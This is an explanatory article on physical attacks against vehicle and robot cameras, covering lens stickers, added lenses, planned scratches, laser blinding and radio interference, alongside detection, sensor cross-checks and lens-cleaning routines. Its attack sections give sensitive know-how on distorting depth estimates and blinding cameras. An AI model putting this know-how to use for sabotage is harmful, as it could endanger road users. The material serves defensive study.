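# Defending vehicle and robot cameras against physical interference: lens care, sensor cross-checks and their limits

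## How cameras are interfered with and what a defence has to do

Self-driving cars, driver-assistance systems, drones and mobile robots use cameras to find lanes, read signs, spot people and judge distances. Cameras are cheap and record fine detail, and on many machines they are the main sensor. But they depend on a lens, an image sensor and wiring, and the lens is on the outside of the machine, where strangers can reach it. Someone can put a film on the lens, scratch it, shine a laser into it, or disturb the electronics with sound or radio waves. The software then works from a wrong image, even though it is running as designed.

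Research on the problem goes back more than a decade. In an early demonstration, Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues, in *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*, blinded a commercial driver-assistance camera in the laboratory with cheap light sources. By the time of Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, there were 121 papers to review on attacks against the sensors of cars, ground robots and drones and on the defences. ("SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", the security field's label for a survey, and several surveys carry it.)

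Tape on a stop sign can also fool a vehicle, but the camera still captures the altered sign accurately. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) leave such tricks out of *SoK*, their survey of sensor weaknesses, for this reason. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an altered sign affects every vehicle that drives past it, while an altered lens affects only the vehicle carrying it. A defender looks for oddities in the scene to detect an altered sign, but inspects the optical path to detect an altered lens. Altered signs, patches on the road and images projected onto walls are therefore a separate subject, but a projector aimed into the lens belongs here.

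### From the scene to the perception model

The front optic is the outermost glass or plastic that light passes through on its way into the camera, either the lens surface or a transparent cover in front of it. An on-lens attack damages the front optic or leaves something on or in front of it. Researchers have tried printed translucent stickers and additional optical elements, and He and colleagues tried scratches. A scratch scatters light unevenly, so a compact bright source such as a headlamp produces a streak across the picture, while diffuse light produces only a weak, spread-out effect. Soiling (dirt, water, ice or other matter on the front optic) happens without an attacker, and a defence has to handle both soiling and attacks.

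Strong light reflects between the surfaces of the lenses that focus the image, leaving flares and ghost images. Attackers can exploit this and other effects by shining a laser, lamp or projector into the camera, a method called light injection. Sound can shake lenses that move to adjust focus. It can also upset the motion sensors that control image stabilisation, and Zhang, Luo and colleagues list blurred frames and missed objects among the results.

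The sensor's light-sensitive elements, the photodiodes, measure brightness but not colour, so manufacturers cover them with a mosaic of tiny colour filters, most often in blocks of one red, one blue and two green. Vehicle cameras sometimes use clear elements in place of some coloured ones. Silicon also responds to near-infrared light, so an invisible beam may still register unless another filter blocks it. In *SoK*, Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) reviewed 42 security papers on the camera pipeline and found none that considered the colour mosaic as a target or a defence, but this gap in the research does not show that the mosaic is safe.

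During exposure, each photodiode builds up charge in proportion to the light that falls on it. Most current cameras use CMOS sensors, commonly with a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of the image one after another. A rapidly flickering light therefore reaches some rows and not others, which leaves stripes in the image. Photodiodes can also saturate, meaning that they reach their maximum value and more light no longer changes it, so detail in that area is lost.

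Automatic exposure counters saturation by lowering the camera's sensitivity when the picture gets too bright, but an attacker can exploit this response. Petit and colleagues explain that a bright light can make the camera lower its sensitivity so far that signs, road edges or pedestrians in the darker background disappear. Real blinding begins when the exposure control cannot lower the sensitivity any further.

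Converters then change the charge into numbers, and a cable or circuit trace carries them to a processor. These metal conductors act as unintended antennas. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two effects of radio interference at this point: corrupted pixels, which look like noisy dots, and lost rows. The processor fills in the two missing colours at every pixel from neighbouring pixels, and when rows are missing it fills them in wrongly, which produces coloured strips. It usually also reduces noise and adjusts tone, which may soften the traces that a later detector would look for.

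The last stage of the path is the perception model, usually a neural network, which picks out objects or estimates depth, meaning how far away each part of the scene is. The attacker does not tamper with the model itself, only with the pixel values it receives, and these carry no record of whether they came from the road, a scratch or a radio transmitter.

### Denial and deception

Interference can cause denial or deception. In denial, the camera delivers only unusable output, such as a white frame, a blur or noise. In deception, it delivers a picture or a distance that looks usable but is false. Xiao and colleagues describe deceptive readings as "seemingly legitimate but erroneous", and relate denial and deception to two standard goals of computer security. Denial attacks availability, which is having the data when needed, and deception attacks integrity, which is having correct data.

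Whether an attack inserts a false object or only disrupts the image depends on the sensor as well as the attacker's equipment. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025) compares how radio interference affects two sensor types. Earlier researchers had controlled individual pixels on CCD sensors, which are still common in science and industry, well enough to insert a nonexistent white car. On CMOS sensors, the usual result is purple stripes, which disrupt recognition but are visible.

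The distinction between denial and deception also becomes less clear when the camera loses only part of its picture. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* that an attacker doesn't need to blind a camera completely, and they model a laser as a bright blot over one region of the image. If the blot covers a pedestrian, the pixels there are useless, but the planning software still receives a list of objects, with the pedestrian left out. An attack that denies the camera part of its image therefore deceives the software that decides whether to brake.

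Deception is harder to detect than denial, mainly because there is no true picture to compare the image with. The values of image-forming pixels change constantly with lighting, texture and motion, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues stress, and a manipulated value can equal a natural one. Heavy denial still shows up in crude statistics of the whole frame. When Petit and colleagues shone a laser into their test camera, the distribution of brightness values shifted clearly towards the bright end, but a small false object may not shift that distribution at all.

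Distance estimates from a single camera are especially vulnerable. One image cannot determine how far away objects are, because many different scenes would produce the same image. A model that estimates depth from one camera therefore relies on cues learned in training, such as edges, shading, highlights and the place where an object meets the ground. A streak across a car's outline alters these cues, and He and colleagues could use it to increase or decrease the estimated distance. The output still looks like an ordinary number. Even a person reviewing the footage may mistake the streak for flare from a worn lens, and the streak appears only when triggered.

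### Other ways to measure distance

A defender can check a camera against a second sensor, such as LiDAR, which sends out laser pulses and times their return. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled about 60 metres, to a surface 30 metres away and back. LiDAR produces a cloud of accurately positioned points, even in the dark, but it is poorly suited to reading signs or lane markings. Attackers can also send it false pulses.

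Radar also measures distance and direction, but it uses radio waves and measures speed as well. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, rate it as robust in fog and rain, with coarser resolution than cameras or LiDAR.

A stereo camera is two cameras a known distance apart. A nearby point lands in noticeably different places in the two images, a distant point in almost the same place. The shift, in pixels, is the disparity. To turn it into distance, take two identical cameras side by side, facing the same way, a distance b apart. Let f be the focal length expressed in pixels, and let a point lie at distance z ahead and X to the right of the left camera. By similar triangles it appears at x_l = f × X / z in the left image. The right camera is b closer to it sideways, so there it appears at x_r = f × (X − b) / z. Subtracting one from the other removes X:

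d = x_l − x_r = f × b / z, and therefore z = f × b / d.

With f = 1,000 pixels and b = 0.5 metres, a disparity of 10 pixels puts the point at 50 metres. If something in the image shifts the match by one pixel, to a disparity of 9, the calculated distance becomes 55.6 metres. At a disparity of 100 pixels the distance is 5 metres, and the same one-pixel error changes the result by only 5 centimetres. Stereo is therefore most sensitive to matching errors at long range. Finding which pixel in one image matches which in the other is harder than the arithmetic, and glare or a smear on one lens interferes with that search.

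Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate, but a vehicle can do this without checking whether the sensors agree. A false reading may then enter the estimate unnoticed. Khan and colleagues also warn that the fusion logic becomes a new point of attack. A cross-check is a separate comparison that raises an alarm when sensors disagree. It is vulnerable to common-mode failure, in which one cause misleads several sensors at once so that they agree on something false. For example, redundant sensors do not help against interference that travels along shared wiring because, as Xiao and colleagues note, it can reach all of them.

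### The five tasks of a defence

A working defence has to prevent interference where it can, detect what gets through, identify the bad sensor, respond, and recover afterwards.

Prevention covers lens hygiene (inspecting, cleaning, protecting and replacing the front optic) as well as filters, shutters and shielding. It will always be incomplete. Xiao and colleagues consider it impractical to eliminate every unintended response from a sensor. Complying with electromagnetic compatibility rules is not enough either, because they address accidental interference, and researchers have disturbed compliant equipment.

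Interference can be detected from one camera's own output, using degradation detection software that judges whether the camera's images are still good enough to rely on, or by cross-checking sensors against each other. When two sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues treat identifying the bad sensors as a separate problem, which requires more hardware. If a vehicle has n cameras and a LiDAR, their method can identify the bad sensors as long as no more than n − 2 are under attack, so a vehicle with three cameras and a LiDAR can tolerate an attack on one sensor.

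Once a system distrusts a sensor, it needs a fallback, which may be to carry on without that sensor, slow down, hand over control or stop. In *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*, Andersson and Dán (2026) argue that detection without an adequate response leaves the system vulnerable. They also criticise the two common responses: switching to a specially cautious controller can be more conservative than the situation requires, and giving suspicious readings less weight doesn't identify which sensor is at fault. Their method continually updates the probability that each sensor is under attack and disables the suspected ones. They tested it on an inverted pendulum, which is much simpler than a car in traffic.

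A defence also has to include recovery, because control software carries its estimates forward and a false reading can keep distorting them after the laser is off. Andersson and Dán store recent measurements to recompute the machine's state as if the suspect sensor had never contributed. *Self-Healing Hybrid Control as a Proxy for Detection and Mitigation* (2025) proposes that, in automated vehicles, controllers fed by different sensors vote, and the system resets the internal state of any that the attack has corrupted. Neither method helps with a scratched cover, which somebody has to replace before the camera returns to service.

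Not every disturbance needs all five. Zhang, Luo and colleagues emphasise that a sensor error matters only if it persists through fusion, tracking and planning and changes what the vehicle does. An error lasting one frame often has no such effect. They also found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against a system with sensor fusion. The literature is therefore a better guide to what an attacker can do to a camera than to a whole vehicle.

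### Detection rates, false alarms and attackers who adapt

A detector's detection rate is the share of checks on attacked sensors that raise an alarm, and its false-alarm rate is the share of checks on healthy sensors that raise one. Making a detector more sensitive raises both rates. Researchers often summarise this trade-off with the equal error rate, which is the false-alarm rate at the setting where it equals the share of attacks missed. Zhang, Yang and colleagues report an equal error rate of 2.7% for their radio-interference detector on one sensor model, which means it detects 97.3% of attacks at that setting.

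Even at that setting, a camera that delivers 30 frames a second would raise about 49 false alarms a minute if every frame were checked. Attacks are also rare. If one frame in a million came from an attacked camera, there would be nearly 28,000 false alarms for each true one. A designer could require three alarms in a row, which would delay detection by a tenth of a second. This would cut false alarms to about two an hour if errors in successive frames were independent, but they seldom are, because low sun or a wet lens persists from one frame to the next. Andersson and Dán therefore let the chance of an alarm in their model depend on whether the previous check raised one.

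Anyone with enough ordinary driving data can measure a defence's false-alarm rate, but the share of attacks it misses is harder to estimate because representative recordings of attacks are scarce. A published detection rate covers only the attacks the researchers thought to try.

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to get past it. Zhang, Luo and colleagues give the example of newer LiDARs, which randomise the timing of their pulses to defeat false echoes but which researchers have since attacked anyway. A good check can still limit such an attacker. With radio interference, Zhang, Yang and colleagues observe, stronger signals do more but are easier to detect. This tradeoff helps the defender less where a faint disturbance in the right place is enough, such as a streak beside a distant car. Studies should therefore report the largest error an attacker can cause without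 setting off the alarm, as well as the detection rate, but few do.

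## Deciding which attacks a camera is exposed to

No vehicle faces every attack in the literature. A passer-by can touch a camera on the outside of a parked taxi, but has to get into a car to touch a lens behind its windscreen. Anyone planning a defence should therefore consider where the camera sits and who can get near it before looking at how much each attack achieved in tests.

### Access, presence and traces

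For an on-lens attack, someone has to touch the front optic, though perhaps only once and briefly. Light injection requires a clear line of sight to the lens. Sound and radio interference can work without line of sight, but the source generally has to be close.

Attacks also differ in whether the attacker has to do anything after installing them. He et al. call an attack passive if nothing more is needed. Stickers, added lenses and scratches are passive, while lasers and projectors are not. A laser or projector has to be present during the attack, but the attacker doesn't. Petit et al. describe three ways of positioning the equipment: in another vehicle that drives ahead of, behind or beside the target, in a roadside object such as a guard rail, or through a dishonest mechanic who has time alone with a vehicle. The mechanic might hide a jamming device on a customer's car, which would then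 jam other vehicles without the customer knowing.

An attacker who stays can choose when the attack takes effect, but is more likely to get caught than one who has left and can no longer control it. A sticker alters every frame once fitted, whereas a scratch affects the image only in suitable light.

An attack with light leaves nothing behind on the vehicle. Petit and colleagues assumed an attacker who does no damage and leaves no trace. The only evidence is then a run of overexposed frames, if the vehicle keeps its recordings. An on-lens attack stays in place until somebody cleans or replaces the front optic, but an inspector still has to recognise it. A scratch is harder to recognise as an attack because it looks like wear, whereas a printed film or an extra lens has no innocent reason to be there.

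Effects are the hardest to compare because researchers measure different quantities: seconds of blindness, the share of images that software mislabels, or the error in a distance estimate in metres. A bigger number in one study therefore doesn't mean that its attack is more dangerous than an attack with a smaller number in another.

### Blinding by light

Petit and colleagues tested a Mobileye C2-270, a driver-assistance camera that sits on the windscreen below the rear-view mirror and warns of lane departures and collisions with pedestrians. In a laboratory, they pointed the camera at a checkerboard, placed lamps half a metre to two metres from the camera, and compared the distribution of brightness in the picture before and after switching the lamps on. They measured similarity as a correlation, which is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

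Steady lamplight had little effect in a lit room, where no lamp brought the correlation below 0.92 at two metres and full power. In the dark, the most effective lamp brought it down to 0.07 at the same distance, though another left it at 0.91. A laser partly blinded the camera regardless of the room lighting.

A light that comes on suddenly is worse than a steady one, because the exposure control needs time to respond. In one test, a lamp shone for five seconds and the picture returned to normal 0.3 seconds after it went out. The camera was blind for 5.3 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 74 metres. A lit room protected the camera much less against sudden light than against a steady lamp. The camera never recovered from the laser, and Petit and colleagues recorded its blinding time as infinite.

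These tests took place at close range, with nothing moving. The light reaching a lens from a lamp falls with the square of the distance, so a lamp at 20 metres has to be a hundred times as strong as one at 2 metres to have the same effect. A laser beam spreads far less, but the attacker has to keep it on a lens about 5 millimetres wide while the car moves. Petit and colleagues expected blinding to work best from a vehicle travelling near the target, because the attacker has to position the light carefully.

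Attackers can use light to falsify a camera's image as well as to blind the camera. He et al. list later attacks that include laser pulses that change the apparent colour of a traffic light, ghost images from a projector, and lens flare that lands on a traffic sign. All of them need equipment pointed at the camera at the right moment.

### Stickers and added lenses

Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, attacked the camera itself by covering its lens with a mostly transparent sticker that carried a few small dots. A dot so close to the lens is far out of focus, so it appears as a faint blurred spot in the same place in every frame. Such spots give an attacker limited control over the image, so Li and colleagues assumed full knowledge of the target software and calculated which spots would mislead it.

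The software was an image classifier, which gives a whole picture a single label. With the sticker on the lens, 49.6% of the time it gave the wrong label the researchers had chosen. For example, it labeled a keyboard as a computer mouse from most viewpoints. Causing any mistake at all was easier than causing a chosen one. In a simulation with realistic spots, accuracy on street signs fell from 64% to 18%, while the classifier gave the chosen wrong label an average of 33% of the time across 50 randomly selected labels.

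A classifier that gets only 64% of clean street signs right is far less accurate than a vehicle needs. Vehicles also don't rely on single labels, but detect many objects in each frame and track them over time. *The Translucent Patch* (Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues, 2021) came closer to these conditions by using a lens patch to attack object detectors, the software that finds and outlines each object in a picture.

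Researchers disagree about how easy lens stickers are to notice. Li and colleagues describe their spots as almost unnoticeable in the picture unless the viewer knows what to look for, but He and colleagues consider stickers conspicuous because they alter every frame and a routine inspection would reveal an unfamiliar film on the lens. Both could be right, since a film can be obvious on the lens and still leave only faint marks in the footage.

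*Optical Lens Attack on Deep Learning Based Monocular Depth Estimation* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) describes LensAttack, which distorts distance estimates by placing an extra lens in front of the camera. An object's size in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so a lens that shrinks the image to 90% of its size makes the object look 1 / 0.9 = 1.11 times as far away. A car at 20 metres then seems to be at 22.2 metres. A lens that enlarges the image makes the car look nearer. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the depth software, because any model that relies on apparent size will make the error. Fitting the lens takes only a short time beside a parked car.

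Zhou and colleagues tried this on the roof cameras of a prototype automated car and on a phone, with a target car 6, 9 or 12 metres away. They report that the estimated distance differed from the false distance the attacker intended by an average of 11.48% for lenses that shrink the image and 29.84% for lenses that enlarge it. A low error means the attacker had good control, but it is weak evidence of control when the intended change is small. In one trial, the lens was meant to make a car 12 metres away appear to be 12.56 metres away. The phone estimated 12.45 metres with the lens and 12.67 metres without it, and both estimates were within 0.9% of the intended distance.

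The average for enlarging lenses also excludes trials in which blur kept the detector from finding the car, even though those trials would be successes for an attacker who only wanted to hide it. He et al. put the shift in LensAttack's physical trials at about 2.7 metres, a figure more useful to a defender than either percentage.

The same group added simulated driving in a longer paper, *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2024), to test how false distances affect the whole vehicle. The vehicle brakes late if its software overestimates the distance to the car ahead. If the software underestimates it, the vehicle may brake hard for no reason and be hit from behind.

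### Scratches that wait for a light

SLASH, a scratch attack by He and colleagues, is due to be presented at the security conference NDSS in March 2027. The attacker needs to be alone with the camera once, such as when the vehicle is parked, serviced or inspected. After that, they do not touch the vehicle again, and they never interfere with its electronics, software or data.

A scratch attack takes more preparation than LensAttack. He and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the camera's approximate characteristics and the family of depth models used with it, and can test the attack on a similar model. The attacker also has to predict roughly where other vehicles will appear in the image, because a given scratch works only over a limited range of distances and angles. But the scratch is permanent, so it can work whenever those conditions recur during the camera's service life.

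The light often comes from the vehicle whose distance the system is estimating, either from its headlights at night or from sunlight reflecting off its body by day. The streak then moves across the image with that vehicle, while the spots from a sticker stay in place.

#### Results on recorded driving

The first tests used nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings with distances measured by LiDAR. He and colleagues added simulated streaks to the pictures and calculated each depth model's relative error,

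(estimated distance − true distance) / true distance,

with and without the scratch. They then subtracted the clean error from the attacked one, which removes whatever error the model makes anyway. A shift of −20% means that the scratch moved the vehicle nearer by a fifth of its true distance. The results for three depth models were as follows.

| Depth model | Time | Error without scratch | Shift from random scratches | Shift from scratch designed for "nearer" | Shift from scratch designed for "farther" |
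|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoDepth2 | Day | +9.6% | −3.0% | −20.3% | +14.3% |
| MonoDepth2 | Night | −11.2% | −7.8% | −29.1% | +8.5% |
| md4all | Day | +6.6% | −1.1% | −15.7% | +11.5% |
| md4all | Night | +13.9% | −3.3% | −32.4% | +23.0% |
| DCPI-Depth | Day | −0.4% | −0.6% | −9.3% | +5.0% |
| DCPI-Depth | Night | +2.9% | +6.2% | −8.8% | +35.9% |

The headline figures, up to 32% nearer and up to 36% farther, thus come from two different models, both tested at night. The error in the final distance estimate also depends on how accurate the model was without the scratch. At night, md4all placed vehicles 13.9% too far away even without it. For a vehicle at 20 metres, the scratch changes md4all's estimate from about 22.8 metres to about 16.3, which is 18.5% too near. It changes DCPI-Depth's estimate for the same vehicle from 20.6 metres to 27.8.

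Even random scratches shifted one model's estimates by nearly 8% at night, so a scratched cover is worth replacing whether or not the damage was deliberate.

A real attacker has to make the scratch before knowing which vehicles the camera will see. When He and colleagues tested their scratches with scenes and vehicles they hadn't used in the design, between 24% and 92% of the shift remained. Less than half remained in four of the twelve combinations of model, lighting and direction. Software that detects vehicles and estimates their distance in one step was less affected, perhaps because it has learned how large vehicles usually are. Its largest shift was 8.5%, but by day it stopped detecting between 6% and 8% of the vehicles.

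#### Results with real covers

In the physical trials, two synchronised cameras filmed a white SUV in an open area beside a car park, one through a clean cover and the other through a scratched one. The site had no LiDAR, so the reported shifts are differences from the clean camera's estimate, which may have been wrong.

When the SUV was standing still, the scratch's effect depended heavily on the angle of the light. The scratch made the SUV appear up to 10.7% nearer by day and up to 16.9% farther at night, but had little effect at many other angles. When the headlights pointed straight at the cameras, the detector missed the SUV in all of the scratched camera's frames, compared with 6.1% of the clean camera's. Main beams blinded both cameras.

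The SUV then drove towards the cameras. The scratch affected distance estimates most when the SUV was 15 to 30 metres away. The shifts reported by He and colleagues were about 4.7 metres by day and 7.0 metres by night. At one point in the daytime trials the shift was larger, and the SUV appeared to be roughly 26 metres away instead of 20. A car at 50 km/h covers 7 metres in half a second, so a braking system would lose about that much time if a 7-metre error made a stationary obstacle look farther away.

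The best evidence that the light and the scratch work together comes from a run with the same scratched cover but the SUV's lights off. The average change over the whole approach was +0.1% for one model and −1.6% for the other, and neither camera lost the vehicle in any frame. Such a scratch could easily go unnoticed on a test drive without bright lights in view.

He and colleagues also ran both cameras with clean covers to measure how much they differed anyway. By day the difference stayed within about 1.5%, but at night it was 3.3% for one model and 5.7% for the other, probably because the two cameras saw the headlights from slightly different angles. At 20 metres, the night-time differences come to 0.7 and 1.1 metres, which may explain part of a night-time shift but not a shift of 7 metres.

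Acrylic and glass covers gave similar results, so glass offers no special protection once it is scratched. In the trials by He and colleagues, however, the cameras never moved, and there was only one target vehicle at one site. They did not test a camera behind a windscreen, where the glass's curvature, coatings and distance from the camera may change the streak. The attack fails when enough other lights produce streaks that cover the planned one.

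Image-processing countermeasures did not eliminate the effect, and a scratch on one camera of a stereo pair still corrupted the measured distances. He and colleagues leave to future work how much of the error would remain in a vehicle that also uses LiDAR or radar. The results are strong evidence that exposed covers need inspection, but much weaker evidence that a scratch could cause a particular crash.

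### What people have done to robotaxis and drones

Outside the laboratory, people have used far cruder methods. Fortune (2023) reported that a group called Safe Street Rebel encouraged people in San Francisco to put traffic cones on the bonnets of empty Waymo and Cruise robotaxis while a state regulator was considering whether to let both companies expand. The cone may stop a car because it blocks a sensor, or because the software correctly recognises it as an obstacle.

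Two later cases involved the sensors directly. In August 2025 prosecutors charged a man over several attacks on robotaxis, according to the SF District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection with Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025). Prosecutors allege that he dived onto a Waymo's bonnet and put a cone over its sensor dome on 4 July, and that he damaged another vehicle's top sensor on 29 July. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and harms, includes a San Francisco passenger's account of someone trying to hide a Waymo's sensors at a traffic light.

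A man in Denver threw eggs at Waymo cars about 30 times after the service opened there in September 2026 (Stumpf, *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*). Nobody has reported that he was aiming at the cameras, but Waymo had to take cars out of service for cleaning. The district attorney's office saw no damage and therefore no crime. The man also used cones, which trap the cars because the software treats them as marking a no-go zone (Tangermann, 2026, *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*), even though the cameras are working as they should.

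During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, people set several Waymo robotaxis on fire and painted slogans on the side of some, as 404 Media (2025) reported. Such paint counts as an on-lens attack only if it reaches a camera.

The closest case to deliberate dazzling occurred in November 2019, when protesters in Santiago, Chile, pointed dozens of handheld lasers at a police drone, which veered off and fell. Stubley (2019), in *Protesters use lasers to tackle heavily armed police and bring down drone*, suggests the lasers may have interfered with the drone's sensors. A laser-safety website's page on the incident, *Chile*, leaves open whether the lasers damaged the camera or whether the operator could still fly the drone and decided to land.

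The reported cases are all vandalism, obstruction or, at most, blinding, so a defender can use real incidents to plan for these attacks. As far as the reports show, nobody tried to make a camera see something false with a printed pattern on the lens, an added lens, a planned scratch or a projected image. Evidence about this kind of deception comes only from experiments.

That does not prove that nobody has tried it. News stories and criminal charges record what bystanders, passengers and police could easily see, such as a cone on a roof. But a deliberate scratch would be mistaken for wear unless somebody examined the cover after an unexplained error.

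### A robotaxi and a windscreen camera compared

A robotaxi carries its cameras on the outside, where strangers can reach at least some of them, even when the car isn't parked. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599*, two men stopped a Waymo in San Francisco in May 2026 and smashed it with a passenger inside, and the car stayed where it was. The risk of being identified may deter some people, but Denver police had pictures of the man with the eggs and had identified his car, and he had still struck about 30 times. However, an operator can inspect its cars whenever they return to base, and LiDAR or radar may keep a false distance reading from a camera from affecting braking.

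When a driver-assistance camera is mounted behind the windscreen, the windscreen is its outermost optical surface. A stranger can dirty it, scratch it or stick something on it from outside, but cannot touch the lens without getting into the cabin. Someone who services, borrows or rents the car can reach the lens. Published results for attacks on the lens apply poorly to the outside of the windscreen, because a mark there is farther from the lens. Zhou and colleagues did their road trials with the added lens inside the vehicle. Private cars also stand unattended for long periods, and often nobody routinely inspects the glass in front of the camera. The camera may also be the only sensor that can measure a given distance.

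The table applies this to both cases. It leaves out sound and radio interference, where exposure depends more on the electronics than on the camera's position.

| Attack | What it requires | Trace | Measured or reported effect | Parked robotaxi | Windscreen-mounted driver-assistance camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering or dirtying | Touch, or a throw from nearby; nobody has to stay | Obvious | Cars out of service in Denver; no controlled measurement | Exposed, with real incidents | Exposed from outside; wipers may remove some of it |
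| Sticker or patch | Touch; nobody has to stay | Film on the optic, faint spots in every frame | Chosen wrong label 49.6% of the time (Li and colleagues) | Exposed until the next careful inspection | Lens exposed only to people with cabin access; outside of the glass untested |
| Added lens | Touch; nobody has to stay | Visible attachment, often blur | Distance shift of about 2.7 metres (Zhou and colleagues) | Exposed, but the attachment is easy to find | Mainly exposed to people with cabin access |
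| Scratch | Touch and preparation; nobody has to stay | Looks like wear; streak only in bright light | Shifts of about 4.7 metres by day and 7.0 by night (He and colleagues) | Exposed, and closest to the tested set-up | Glass within reach, effect unknown |
| Blinding by light | Line of sight; equipment present throughout | None on the vehicle; overexposed frames | Blind for 5.3 seconds in one close-range test (Petit and colleagues) | Little to gain while parked; exposed once it drives | Exposed while driving; laboratory tests on this type of camera |
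| Deception by light | Line of sight, careful aim and timing; equipment present throughout | None on the vehicle; false detail in the frames | False traffic-light colours and ghost images in experiments | Little to gain while parked; possible once it drives | Possible while driving; no known field case |

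## Inspecting, cleaning and replacing lenses and covers

A sticker, an added lens or a scratch stays on the camera after the attacker leaves, so finding and removing it ends the attack. Inspecting, cleaning and replacing lenses and covers is therefore the most direct defence against on-lens attacks, and fleets need to do it anyway because of rain, mud and insects. It does not protect against lasers, sound or radio interference.

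The evidence that lens care helps comes from research on ordinary dirt and bad weather, where nobody was trying to defeat the cleaning. Its value against deliberate interference is inferred from those results.

### A maintenance routine in order

For a fleet that returns to a depot, a sensible routine has six steps:

1. Limit who can reach the vehicle, and note each time it stands unattended or goes to an outside workshop.
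2. Look at every front optic before anyone washes it, and photograph whatever is there.
3. Wash and dry it, then look again.
4. Take a picture through the clean optic and compare it with a reference picture from when the optic was new.
5. Replace a cover that still changes the picture, and take a new reference picture through its replacement.
6. Record the findings, who did the work and the serial number of any cover that came off.

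Inspection comes before washing because a wash can destroy evidence of tampering. If someone has smeared grease over a lens, the inspection photograph may be the only record of it after the wash. Automatic camera washing on the road can destroy evidence too, and an operator could reduce this problem by saving one picture from just before each wash and one from just after.

The person who inspects the camera is alone with it long enough to carry out a scratch attack. An operator can limit this risk by having software make the comparison in step 4, or by having a second person look at the pictures.

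How often to inspect depends on how long the operator can tolerate a damaged camera in service. If attackers strike at random times and every inspection finds the damage, a scratched lens stays in service for half the inspection interval on average. The average is half a day for a robotaxi checked nightly and six months for a private car that a garage inspects once a year.

### How a car cleans its own cameras

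Most systems start with a water jet. Continental (2017), a German parts maker, described one that pipes water from a tank to a nozzle at the lens when the camera detects that it needs washing. For winter, Continental adds antifreeze to the water. Valeo, a French competitor, clears ice with warm water, according to *SoilingNet* (Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues, 2019), and some systems also have an air blower to remove the remaining drops.

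Air does not always remove what water leaves behind. *Experimental Analysis of Various Blockage Performance for LiDAR Sensor Cleaning Evaluation* (Son, Lee and colleagues, 2023) rates wipers as the most effective of the options it reviews because they touch the dirt, but raises doubts about their cost, looks and durability. Electrical methods, such as ultrasonic cleaning, need no moving blade. In ultrasonic cleaning, the lens vibrates under a thin film of liquid, and tiny bubbles in the film collapse against the surface and loosen the dirt (WardsAuto, *I Can See Clearly Now*). Another method uses electric fields to push droplets across the cover. *Continuous Droplet-Actuating Platforms via an Electric Field Gradient* (2021) describes a laboratory test in which a drop of rainwater moved this way carried off sand and dirt particles up to a millimetre across.

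Software that recognises dirt in the camera's own images usually triggers the wash. A false alarm wastes water as well as time, which is why Uřičář and colleagues want few of them. A Continental engineer told Consumer Reports that future automated cars might need 12 to 14 cameras, enough to make fluid consumption a concern. If a car with 12 cameras had a three-litre tank and used 20 millilitres per wash, both invented figures, the tank would hold enough for 150 washes, or about 12 per camera. Valeo says its *Centricam* camera washer uses 58% less liquid per camera than a nozzle, which would stretch the same tank to about 357 washes.

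An empty tank disables the jets, and someone who kept dirtying the same car could empty it early. Operators should therefore treat the fluid level as part of the camera's condition. A jet that cleans one component can also dirty the windscreen or block another component's view. *Vehicle Self-Soiling from Exterior Cleaning Mechanisms* (2026) presents a way to simulate where the fluid goes.

### Measured cleaning performance

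Fresh dirt comes off easily. Son and colleagues sprayed 3.5 grams of a dust-and-water mixture onto the hard-coated plastic window of a LiDAR, then applied water for one second and air for one second. They used five kinds of dust, at concentrations of 10%, 30% and 50%. While the dirt was wet, the wash cleared at least 94.5% of the window at the 10% and 30% concentrations.

Five minutes of drying under a heater made little difference to weak mixtures of three of the dusts but made stronger mixtures much harder to remove. Drying reduced the share of the window cleaned of artificial bird droppings by 62 percentage points. A 50% mixture of kaolin, a fine clay, was the worst case and hardly came off even when wet. A second wash helped a great deal with several of the stubborn mixtures, so a cleaning system should check the image after a wash and repeat the wash if necessary. Son and colleagues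 tested a LiDAR window rather than a camera lens, and they used a weak wash, so a stronger one might do better.

Rain and spray are a different problem because more water arrives while the system is cleaning. Walz, Bijelic and colleagues (2021), in *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles*, put a camera behind a windscreen and parked a car fitted with spray nozzles 10 metres ahead. They used average precision to score how well software detected the car. This measure accounts for both missed and false detections, and a perfect score is 1.

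| Condition | Spray, wipers off | Spray, wipers on | No spray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.0003 | 0.709 | 1.0 |
| Night, brake lights off | 0.005 | 0.294 | 1.0 |
| Night, brake lights on | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.939 |

The camera was useless without wipers and worked fairly well with them during the day. At night, even with wipers, it barely worked when the brake lights were on, because the spray scattered the red light. These scores slightly overstate the benefit of wipers, because Walz and colleagues left out pictures in which a blade was visible.

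In a driven version of the test, the spraying car overtook at a speed difference of 10 km/h and cut in. Its spray blocked the following car's camera for three to four seconds with the wipers at full speed. At 60 km/h, the following car travels 50 to 67 metres in that time. The durations are approximate because a human observer judged from the pictures when the view was too poor to steer by.

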